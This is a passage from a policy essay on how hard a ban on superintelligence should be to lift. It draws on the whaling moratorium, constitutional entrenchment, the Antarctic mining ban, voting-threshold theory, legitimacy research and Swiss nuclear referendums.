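| 2006 | Resolution that the moratorium is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% | Over 50% |
| 2018 | Declaration that the moratorium should stay | 40 | 27 | 60% | Over 50% |
| 2018 | Japanese plan to allow some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% | 75% |

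The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, but the limits were to be kept under review, so the whaling moratorium was not written as a permanent ban. By 1990 at the latest, the Commission was to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. But the text included no rule for what would happen if members disagreed, so the zero limits stay in place until a three-quarters vote changes them.

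Neither side has had a three-quarters majority since. Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* describes the 2006 resolution, which had a majority but could not lift the ban. If the moratorium had needed readopting in 2018, its supporters' 60% would not have been enough. Members might have voted differently if those votes had been binding, but the default seems to have determined the outcome for decades.

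The scientific work was largely done by 1994, when the Commission endorsed a cautious procedure for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the procedure. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains that members wanted an inspection scheme first, and that talks on the scheme reached an impasse in 2007. In 2018 Japan proposed letting a simple majority change the Schedule whenever a committee recommended the change by consensus. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Resolution on Way Forward of the IWC* (2018) argues that this would help both sides, since the deadlock also blocks conservation measures. The proposal needed three quarters of the vote and got 40%.

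Governments that wanted to hunt whales found ways round the ban. A member that objects to a change within about 90 days is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium, and Norway and Russia have never withdrawn their objections, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Iceland did not object in time, so it left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan withdrew its objections in 1987 and 1988 but gave its whalers permits to kill whales for scientific research, which the convention allows. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme killed more whales than its scientific aims could justify.

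Japan finally announced on 26 December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission. A member that gives notice by 1 January leaves on the following 30 June. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly carried out the review it was due to complete by 1990. Japanese ships resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, but only in Japan's own waters. They stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where Japan had relied on research permits that only members can issue.

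Even so, whaling has shrunk. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, but Norway, Japan and Iceland together killed fewer than 1,000 in 2023. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because many stocks had collapsed and fewer people wanted the meat.

The three-quarters rule also blocks stricter protection. South American governments have proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that the proposal fell four votes short again in October 2026, with two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, absent. At the same meeting, a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling was withdrawn before a vote, according to Alberts (2026) in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

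If all 89 members vote, lifting the ban takes 67 votes and blocking a sanctuary takes 23. A high threshold therefore makes lobbying for a change more expensive than lobbying against one. The Japan Times' *Japan formally announces IWC withdrawal to resume commercial whaling* (2018) mentions allegations of vote-buying on both sides. According to OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, when the commissioner for Antigua and Barbuda, which has never hunted whales commercially, was asked about a bargain with Japan, the commissioner pointed to more than $200 million of Japanese support over two decades and asked whether that was wrong.

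An AI treaty could copy the whaling convention's voting threshold but leave out its right to object. The whaling moratorium helped whales even though Norway stayed outside it, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one capable country exempted itself. The treaty should also stop states from leaving and rejoining on better terms, as Iceland did.

### Bans in a constitution

Amending the US Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states (38 of 50), so thirteen states can block an amendment. Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated, presumably by counting narrow majorities in the smallest states, that less than 2% of the population could prevent one, according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*.

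The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919, put a ban on making and selling intoxicating liquor into the US Constitution. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write it, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed the repeal in December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed it. The high threshold for amending the Constitution probably kept Prohibition going for a few extra years, but it gave the ban little protection once opinion had turned.

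Comparisons between countries also suggest that the formal rule matters less than one might expect. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) found that the choice of amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than amendment culture, a shared attitude towards whether amending is desirable. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reproduces an earlier study's list of the hardest constitutions to amend, which includes those of Germany and Japan. Germany amended its constitution more than 60 times in 75 years, while Japan never amended its own.

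Ginsburg and Melton measured culture by how often a country amended its previous constitution, which is a questionable proxy. The United States scores zero because its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. But amending the Articles required the consent of all 13 states, and several attempts failed because one or two refused. The low score therefore partly reflects the amendment rule, which the measure was meant to be separate from. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* also cites a series of studies in which rigid rules do constrain political elites. It is reasonable to conclude that a high threshold delays change, but nobody can tell from the threshold how long the delay will be.

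The Articles also show that people may bypass a rule that is too rigid. In 1787 the delegates sent to revise them instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it. Courts can also change a constitution without changing its text. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many scholars think new rules of supreme law can emerge and become entrenched without formal amendment. A court that read "superintelligence" narrowly could end a constitutional ban without a vote to repeal it.

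### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments altogether. Germany's protects human dignity and the federal system in this way. Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) reports such clauses in 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 and 54% of those adopted between 1989 and 2013, though these figures don't show whether the clauses work.

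Formally, reversing an unamendable ban requires a new constitution, but countries replace their constitutions more often than one might expect. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview with Leviton, the legal scholar Richard Albert puts the average life of a constitution at 19 years worldwide and 43 years in democracies. Albert also describes the constitution that John Locke wrote for Carolina in 1669, which was meant to be unamendable. The colony's owners revised it several times within 30 years, and the colonists never fully accepted it.

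A court can also set aside an unamendable clause. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and prohibited any change to that limit. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the limit did not apply, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. Elsewhere, a legislature might first delete the clause that forbids an amendment and then pass the amendment. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that in the United States no rule is beyond amendment.

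Perhaps the best argument against clauses that forbid future amendment is the one Congress sent to the states in March 1861, which would have barred any amendment giving Congress power to abolish slavery. Its supporters were as sure as anyone is now that they knew what should be permanent. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot.

### The Antarctic mining ban

Antarctica's mining ban is harder to leave than most treaties. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, governments agreed a convention that would have allowed mining under controls, but it could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. In May 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, which was enough to block it. France took Australia's side, and in October 1991 the same governments adopted a ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic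 Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. The ban took effect on 14 January 1998, after all 26 Consultative Parties (the countries with decision-making rights in 1991) had ratified it.

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though people often call it a 50-year ban. The procedure for amending it changes after 50 years, and Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) reproduces that procedure in full.

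| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Change before 14 January 2048 | Every Consultative Party must agree |
| Review conference after that date | Any one Consultative Party can demand it |
| Adoption of a change at the conference | A majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 1991 Consultative Parties (20 of 26) |
| Entry into force | Ratification by three quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26 from 1991 |
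| Replacement | A change to the mining ban must include a binding system for deciding whether mining is acceptable |
| Exit | If the change is not in force three years after adoption, any party can give two years' notice |

The later procedure is only slightly easier, because in practice only the three newest of the current 29 Consultative Parties lose their vetoes in 2048. The other 26 must all still ratify, and they already exceed the 22 needed for three quarters. The three-quarters requirement will add nothing unless the number of Consultative Parties rises above 34.

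The right to leave matters more. An earlier draft would have required unanimity even after 50 years, but the United States insisted on a right to leave. Suppose a conference adopts a change in June 2049 and one of the 26 refuses to ratify it. From June 2052 any party can give notice that it will leave, and from June 2054 it can mine without following the ban or the new controls. The refusing state therefore risks unregulated mining, which gives it a reason to compromise. A state that refuses to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty faces no such consequence. But seven of the 26 can stop the right to leave from arising by voting against the change at the conference, because the right depends on the change being adopted.

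Nobody has mined in Antarctica under the ban, but the ban has been fairly easy to keep, since minerals elsewhere are much cheaper to reach. The consensus requirement that protects the ban also prevents stricter rules on other matters. In May 2026 China, with Russia's support, blocked special protection for emperor penguins, as The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports.

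A ban on superintelligence could usefully copy the replacement rule, so that nobody could lift the ban until a working licensing system was ready to take over. But waiting fifty years for an easier review would be far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

### Locks on the hardware

A country that has dismantled its chip factories needs several years to reverse the decision, whatever its laws allow. Physical measures work even against a government that ignores its own constitution, but they do not work for ever. South Africa took apart its six nuclear weapons around 1990 but kept the enriched uranium, which is the hardest part to make. Similarly, a country that scrapped its data centres would still have its engineers and their published methods.

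Chips could also carry a lock that stays open only with regular permission from several states. Suppose three states hold the keys, and each has a 10% chance per year of refusing for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. If all three must agree, there is a 27% chance each year that hospitals and banks lose the chips they depend on. If any two are enough, the chance falls to about 3%, but two states can then approve a dangerous run over the third's objection.

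Chip locks also need legal backing. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare technical controls, chip tracking and legal force to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. A manufacturer outside the scheme could make chips without the lock, and a government that repealed the requirement could order unlocked chips from its own factories. Older chips without the lock would still work, and better training methods would make them more useful each year.

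### Is it worth tying the hands of later voters?

The usual argument for entrenchment is that people who expect to be tempted should bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A legislature might expect that companies worth trillions of dollars will press it to lift a ban, and that a frightened majority might give in after a rival's breakthrough. The philosopher Jon Elster popularised the comparison with Ulysses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He was more sceptical in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he argued that people who write constitutions usually want to bind others rather than themselves.

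Making a ban hard to reverse can also reassure rivals. If China expects the next Congress to repeal an American ban, it has a reason to keep its chips and engineers ready to resume training. If the ban takes many years to lift, China has more time to notice a change of policy. This reassurance works only if China can check that the United States is obeying the ban, and a ban that is slow to lift also leaves the United States slow to react if China cheats.

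Thomas Jefferson made the classic argument against binding later generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Sanford Levinson makes a more practical objection in Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution*. He says the real problem is that amending the US Constitution has become nearly impossible, so disputes that voters could settle go to judges instead. A mistaken AI ban would also deprive people of medicines and other benefits, and these losses would grow with every year it lasted.

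To see how these considerations trade off, suppose there is an 80% chance that lifting the ban would be safe, with a benefit of 100 in the invented units used earlier, and a 20% chance that it would be dangerous. Each reviewing body approves lifting with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous, and the bodies make their mistakes independently. The table gives the average value of each rule, where a ban that is never lifted counts as 0.

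| Approvals needed to lift the ban | Harm of 200 | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 52 | 4 | −536 |
| Two | 48 | 33 | −129 |
| Three | 40 | 36 | −13 |
| Four | 32 | 31 | 17 |
| Nobody can lift it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more harm a mistake could do, the more approvals the rule should require to lift the ban. But an unamendable ban is not the best choice in any column of the table, because enough independent reviewers can tell safe from dangerous fairly reliably.

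That changes if the reviewers share their mistakes. Suppose there is some chance that all of them repeat one body's judgement. If the harm is 10,000 and that chance is above about 4%, allowing the ban to be lifted is not worthwhile, however many approvals are required. The case for an unamendable ban therefore depends on believing both that a mistake would be enormously harmful and that future reviewers may all be wrong together. Many supporters of a ban believe both, but they are still relying on the present generation to have judged the matter correctly with less evidence than later generations will have.

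### Entrenching the wrong definition

The 1982 moratorium on whaling applies to minke whales even where stocks are abundant, which is why Japan and Norway think it is too broad. It does not apply to dolphins and small whales, and campaigners quoted by Rhein-Zeitung say that hunters kill more than 100,000 of these each year. The scope of a ban on superintelligence would probably be harder to define, because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, while the meaning of "whale" was already clear in 1982.

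Sanders and Casar define it as any system that meets either of two tests. A system meets the first if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition could easily be too broad. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but a strict court might decide that some current models already meet the definition. Congress could correct the definition within months if it were in an ordinary law, but correcting it in the US Constitution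 would require the approval of 38 states, so any 13 that disliked AI or wanted something in return could block the change.

The second definition could be too narrow. A developer could argue that its model was able to plan a coup but not to carry one out, or that no single system was dangerous although several working together were. Inspectors cannot safely run the test that would settle the dispute. Al Ramiah and colleagues oppose using tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. If the definition were entrenched and too narrow, dangerous training would stay legal unless a supermajority voted to forbid it.

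A FLOP threshold is much clearer, but it permits more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose a constitution banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given result kept falling threefold each year. After ten years, a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP would match what first took 10²⁵. A single H100 chip could do that run in two days. The trend may well not last ten years, but while it did, the constitution would still permit every run below 10²⁵ FLOP.

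One option is to entrench a ban on superintelligence but leave the definition of the word to ordinary law. A later Congress could then loosen the ban by defining superintelligence to exclude any system people wanted to build. Congress loosened Prohibition this way. The Eighteenth Amendment did not define "intoxicating", so Congress set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In 1933 it raised the limit to 3.2%, and Americans could legally buy beer eight months before the amendment was repealed.

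It would be safer to let a regulator tighten the definition quickly but require a supermajority to loosen it. The regulator could then respond if training gets cheaper or the definition proves too narrow. A definition that is too broad would be harder to correct, so the law would also need exemptions for particular systems, such as a medical model that had passed independent tests. These exemptions should lapse after a year or two unless renewed, and no government should be able to grant them to its own developers, the way Japan granted research permits to its own whalers.

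## Who should decide, and what makes the decision legitimate

If loosening a ban takes a two-thirds vote, the drafters still have to decide who votes. American senators, the world's governments and a panel of scientists could easily reach different decisions, and anyone who disliked the result would ask why they should accept it.

The psychologist Tom Tyler defined legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just. People can misjudge a procedure, whether it is good or bad, so whoever designs it has to consider both whether a decision deserves acceptance and whether people will accept it.

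### Three grounds for accepting a decision

People may accept a decision they dislike because they had a say in it, because the procedure was fair, or because the result protects them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called having a say "input" legitimacy and good results "output" legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy for the quality of the procedure in between.

| Who decides | Did those affected have a say? | Is the procedure fair? | Does the result protect them? |
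|---|---|---|---|
| President, by executive order | Only by electing the president, usually over other issues | Little has to be public beforehand, though courts can review the order | It can come in time, but a successor can revoke it |
| Legislature | Citizens of one country, through representatives | Debates and votes are public, but lobbyists have influence | A law lasts longer, but may come too late |
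| Referendum | Adult citizens of one country, directly | Votes count equally, but somebody chooses the question | Voters can't easily adjust the details later |
| Council of leading states | At best, the citizens of those states | Governments negotiate mostly in private | It could stop training in all the leading countries |
| Expert body | No | It can publish its evidence and reasons, but appointments may be biased | It can recognise technical dangers early |
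| Company board | Shareholders only | Meetings are private and the company profits from the run | It can stop its own runs at once, but nobody else's |

The members of an expert body may be the best judges of whether a training run has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but they have no special knowledge of whether that chance is worth taking. A legislature can decide that in advance by setting the acceptable level of risk in law and leaving the experts to estimate each run's risk.

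Protection alone is also a weak basis for legitimacy, because nobody can confirm that a decision protected people until afterwards, and any government can claim to protect people who never chose it.

Company boards do worst in the table, yet they make most of these decisions today. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Scripps News. Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from choices.

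### Majority rule and minority vetoes

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only voting rule for two options that always gives a result (even if that is a tie), counts all voters equally, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule does not treat the options alike, because a pause with 60% support would fail.

In *The Logic of Democracy* (2006), Anthony McGann argues that supermajority rules protect only minorities that like things as they are, although supporters defend the rules as a protection for minorities in general. If a pause needs 60%, 41% of voters can keep the other 59% exposed to a risk they want to stop. McGann also argues that minorities are safer under majority rule, because a losing group can offer some of the winners a better deal and form a new majority. This argument is good for a training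 limit reviewed every year, but much weaker if the vote permits a training run that nobody can undo, because the losers may never get another chance to bargain.

Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2013) that supermajority rules fail to give citizens' judgements equal weight. She would protect fundamental rules by making majorities take longer and deliberate more. She also objects that choosing any particular threshold, such as 60% rather than 70% or 80%, is arbitrary. Qvortrup and Trueblood reply in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (2023) that the right threshold can depend on the context without being arbitrary. Moldovanu and Rosar's formula is one way to calculate it, but people would first have to agree on how much the future matters.

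Qvortrup and Trueblood want a minimum turnout in every binding referendum on a constitutional question, and sometimes a larger majority as well. They think arguing after a vote about what counts as a majority is more dangerous than missing a threshold that everyone knew beforehand. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required turnout above 50% and at least 55% in favour, and 55.5% voted yes.

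The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against requiring either a minimum turnout or a minimum share of the electorate in favour. It says a minimum turnout treats people who stay at home as if they had voted no. A minimum turnout can also reward a boycott. Suppose the minimum is 50%, and 45% of the electorate would vote for a ban and 10% against. If they all vote, turnout is 55% and the ban passes, but if the opponents stay at home, turnout is 45% and the ban fails.

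Qvortrup and Trueblood also argue that special majorities seldom change the result. Of 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015, 228 failed, but only nine because they lacked a majority of the cantons. This count probably understates the effect of special majorities, since campaigners may not propose measures that could never reach the threshold.

### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

The best-known economic argument for a higher threshold is in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They consider someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which votes they will lose. Raising the required share of votes lowers that person's external costs, which are the harm from decisions others impose on them, but raises decision costs, which are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. The best threshold minimises the total of the two.

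For example, suppose that k is the required share of votes, external costs are 100(1 − k)² and decision costs are 60k², in invented units. The total is lowest when k is 100/160, or 62.5%. If losing a vote does twice as much harm, the best threshold rises to 200/260, or about 77%. So a vote that could ruin the losers should require broader agreement than a routine one.

Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, shows that this result depends on the shape of the two curves. External costs may stay high until almost everyone has to agree. Buchanan and Tullock expected this when a vote could take away property that people had relied on keeping. Persuading voters may also get easier as more of them agree, because people follow their allies. If both are true, the best rule is either unanimity or no collective decision at all. Several thresholds can also be equally good,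 so a designer needs another reason to choose among them.

A ban that requires a court to destroy a company's weights and chips resembles the confiscation Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. The owners would reasonably want their consent to be required, but other people also have something to lose.

### When doing nothing is also imposed on people

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, external costs fall to zero under unanimity, because nobody can impose a decision on anyone who objects. They consider the harm that private activity does to others separately, when they ask whether to leave that activity to private choice. If a pause in AI training required unanimity, one voter who opposed it could keep everyone else exposed to a risk they had never agreed to.

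We can add a third cost, which rises with the threshold, for warranted pauses that fail to pass. If this cost is 40k², the best threshold in the example falls from 62.5% to 50%. If the cost is 140k², the best threshold is one third, so a minority should be able to stop the run.

If the law already forbids large training runs and the vote is on whether to permit one, the harm imposed on those outvoted is the risk from the run, which supports a very high threshold for approval. Concern for people who never agreed to a risk therefore leads to much the same rule as concern about irreversible choices.

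A stop also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die before an AI system finds a treatment for them. Some people think this harm counts for less, because nobody is entitled to a medicine that does not exist yet. Others reply that a government that forbids the research is actively keeping the medicine from them. Someone who accepts this reply would want a higher threshold for a long pause.

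It would also be impossible to get consent from everyone exposed to a risk. If drivers needed every pedestrian's permission, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably passes this test, since most people it endangers also use the roads. A training run would have more trouble passing if a few companies received the profits while everyone faced the danger, including children and people not yet born, who cannot vote under any of these rules.

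### What makes losers accept a result

In *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*, Arnesen (2019) describes an experiment in Norway on referendums about European Union membership. The experiment varied the turnout, the size of the majority, and whether the result matched the respondent's own view. The share who thought the government should follow the result ranged from nearly everyone to a quarter, depending on the combination. People on the losing side wanted a larger majority before they accepted the result as a mandate. This may help explain why the Brexit result remained so disputed, though Arnesen warns that the Norwegian study does not directly address Britain.

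*The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* (Arnesen) reports a larger set of experiments, with 17,956 people in six European countries, which found that it takes more to make people accept an unwanted change than an unwanted status quo. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports the same bias in seven countries. If this is also true of AI, opponents of a training ban would be harder to reconcile to losing a vote than its supporters would be. That would give AI companies an advantage simply because they started training before anyone held a vote. Someone designing the voting rule might require a larger majority for a ban to keep the peace, but the experiments do not show that the losers deserve one.

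Repeated votes can create a different problem, because the same people may lose each time. Kern, Marien and Muradova tested this in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* with 2,146 people in Ireland in early 2019. Each person voted in three mock referendums, on shortening the wait for a divorce, lowering the voting age, and removing an article about women's life in the home from the constitution. After each vote, the researchers announced a randomly chosen, made-up result, so some people lost every time and others never did.

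People who lost the first vote rated their willingness to accept the decision 1.79 points lower than the winners did, on a 1-to-7 scale. Each further loss reduced their acceptance again. Average ratings of the process's fairness fell from 5.82 among people who won all three votes to 5.09 among those who lost all three, although everyone went through the same process.

Trust in the wider political system was more robust, and one or two losses had no significant effect on it. Satisfaction with democracy, on a 0-to-10 scale, rose during the survey by 0.47 points among people who won every vote and by 0.21 among those who lost every vote. The difference is small, and the experiment can't show what years of real defeats would do, because the losses came minutes apart in votes with nothing at stake. But Kern and colleagues suggest that a single win might be enough to preserve people's belief that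 they have a fair chance next time.

### Swiss votes on nuclear power

Switzerland has voted on nuclear power for nearly 50 years, and both sides have won several times. In 1979, voters rejected much stricter licensing by 51% to 49%, as NZPA-Reuter's *Swiss poll rejects N-power curbs* reported. In 1984, they also rejected a ban on further plants. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, opponents of nuclear power collected signatures for two more proposals, one to close all the existing plants and another to stop the government from licensing new ones for ten years.

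On 23 September 1990, 52.9% of Swiss voters rejected the phase-out but 54.6% approved the moratorium (Buri and Schloeth, 1991, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990*). The government and both houses of parliament had opposed the moratorium. Turnout was only 39.2%, so about 21% of the electorate approved it, and a 50% turnout requirement would have blocked it.

In a survey after the vote, 266 people said they had supported both proposals, 191 had opposed both, and 83 had supported only the moratorium. The results differed because of this last group. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed with four statements.

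| Statement | Yes to both | Yes to the moratorium only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phase-out would make Switzerland more dependent on other countries | 20 | 67 | 90 |
| A phase-out is feasible within 20 to 25 years | 87 | 45 | 22 |
| The moratorium limits the country's freedom in energy policy | 30 | 31 | 68 |
| Nuclear power is too dangerous at present, and we need a pause for thought | 93 | 64 | 31 |

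People who supported only the moratorium mostly thought that a phase-out was too risky but that a pause would do them little harm. Menzi (2010), in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*, notes that the campaigners had promised this, since the country could still return to nuclear power if it ran short of electricity. A single vote on the phase-out would not have recorded this group's support for a moratorium. The survey overstated that support, putting it at 64% of those who voted, so the group's true size is uncertain.

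The wording of the phase-out proposal also mattered. The proposal required the plants to close "as soon as possible" without giving a date, although its sponsors mentioned 2030 in the official voting booklet. In the survey, 37% of the people who described the proposal thought it meant an immediate exit. Buri and Schloeth think that a date in the text might have won over some people who supported only the moratorium. Anyone who puts an AI pause on a ballot should therefore write the timetable into the question.

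The moratorium expired after ten years. In 2003 almost 60% of voters refused to extend it, and two thirds rejected closing the nuclear industry by 2014, as Swissinfo's *Voters throw out nuclear ban* reported. Electricity companies then applied to build new nuclear plants, but the government suspended the applications after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The Swiss parliament has, by contrast, kept extending the moratorium on genetically modified crops.

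In 2016, Swiss voters rejected, by 54.2% to 45.8%, a plan to shut the country's last nuclear plant in 2029 (Nanaimo News Now, *Swiss reject plan to speed up exit from nuclear energy*). Six months later, 58.2% approved an energy law that banned new plants and let the existing ones run as long as they were safe (Dalton, 2017, *Country Votes To Follow Germany And Phase Out Nuclear Energy*).

Parliament voted to lift that ban in June 2026. Supporters wanted more electricity in winter, when Switzerland relies on imports, and a way to replace fossil fuels. Opponents submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026), and voters will decide on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). Even if they lift the ban, Michel thinks a new plant is unlikely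 to start operating before 2045 (*Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, 2026). The large electricity companies will not commit to building one.

This series of votes let the Swiss change course after accidents and as climate policy and energy prices changed, without either side winning permanently. The process was also very slow. The campaign for the 1990 moratorium began four years before the vote, which is long enough for better training methods to make a fixed FLOP threshold far too loose. Swiss voters could also learn from two disasters in other countries, but an AI disaster might leave no survivors to learn from it.

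### Two governments deciding for everyone

MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China control of the council that votes on training limits, although about four fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. Other countries that joined could request inspections and send representatives to the division that decides which AI research to restrict, but they could not vote on the limits unless the council admitted them.

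The case for such a small council is that it could act, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries and each additional veto makes a necessary stop more likely to fail. If an uncontrolled system would kill everyone, a stop protects people in Kenya and Peru, whom nobody consulted, as much as people in California.

Protection is a much weaker argument when the same two governments want to raise the limit. They could agree to a risky training run and share the profits while exposing everyone to the danger. They could also use safety as an excuse to keep competitors out. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent, but the draft treaty still lets members act against outsiders that try to build superintelligence.

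States without frontier developers differ in bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, so the council would need cooperation from the Netherlands and Taiwan. Most other countries have no such leverage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many of those states complain that the nuclear powers never kept that promise. An AI treaty could give states without frontier developers a firmer guarantee, such as access to medical models on the same terms as council members.

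It would be better still to give other countries a vote on increases in risk. The United States and China could stop training runs or lower the limit by themselves, but would need approval from two thirds of all members to raise it. The other members could then reject added risk without being able to block a stop. But they could also hold back useful systems, or sell their votes, as some members of the whaling commission allegedly did. None of this is close to happening. Scripps News reports that President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the UN General Assembly the day before Altman spoke.

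### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery, usually so that the group matches the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the question over several weekends, and make recommendations. This gives ordinary people a say without requiring everyone to study the subject.

Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 such members. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended that abortion be legal without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum the following year, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. In 2004, the 160 members of British Columbia's assembly recommended a new electoral system by 146 votes to 7. About 57% of voters supported the change the next year, Qvortrup and Trueblood report, but it needed 60%. In a second vote in 2009, support fell to 39%.

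Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people in 2024 to advise on European AI policy. The nearest precedent for a worldwide decision is the Global Assembly of 2021, which selected 100 people by lottery to discuss climate change. If its seats matched population exactly, about four members would be American and 17 Chinese, and most would come from countries without frontier developers.

An assembly of 100 randomly chosen people should not make a binding decision by simple majority. If 55% of the world's people supported a pause, the assembly would still have about a 13% chance of containing a majority against it. Whoever chose its experts could also influence the members, and voters could not remove those members afterwards. An assembly seems better suited to drafting the options and release conditions for a referendum, because the public would then judge its work.

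### What opinion polls can settle

Americans have supported slower AI development by large margins. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed as a result.

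A legislator cannot tell from these polls which procedure to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want a release condition and people who want a permanent ban. In the Gallup survey, nearly everyone wanted some rules, but only about half thought the government should write them. People may also want slower development and still object to giving China a veto over American training runs.

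Suppose 24% of voters want Congress to impose a pause, 20% want a treaty, 20% want a referendum and 36% want no pause. A pause has 64% support, but no method of imposing one has a majority. If the supporters of each method would rather have no pause than one imposed another way, all three proposals fail.

People's preferences about procedure also depend on whether they expect to win. Hannah Werner found in *If I'll win it, I want it* (2020) that people are more likely to support a referendum on an issue if they think most others share their opinion. A more useful poll would follow the Norwegian experiment and ask people which procedures they would accept if the decision went against them.

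## Matching the procedure to the decision: a pause, a limit and a permanent ban

The best voting rule depends on how often voters are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unwarranted pause usually delays training by some months, but failing to pause when the danger is real may be catastrophic. With a permanent ban, the worse mistake is often to pass it wrongly, because it may last for decades, whereas failing to pass it does limited harm as long as a pause is still available.

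### What each mistake costs

The three bodies from the earlier example each approve a warranted stop with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.3. If a stop is equally likely to be warranted or unwarranted, the expected loss under a rule is half the chance of missing a warranted stop times the loss from missing it, plus half the chance of approving an unwarranted stop times the loss from approving it.

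Suppose that for a pause, a missed danger does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10. For a ban, suppose a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm and a failure to ban does 10. These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio within each pair affects the ranking.

| Rule | Warranted stop missed | Unwarranted stop approved | Expected loss, pause | Expected loss, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 0.200 | 0.300 | ½ (20 + 3) = 11.5 | ½ (2 + 30) = 16.0 |
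| All three must agree | 0.488 | 0.027 | ½ (48.8 + 0.27) = 24.5 | ½ (4.88 + 2.7) = 3.8 |
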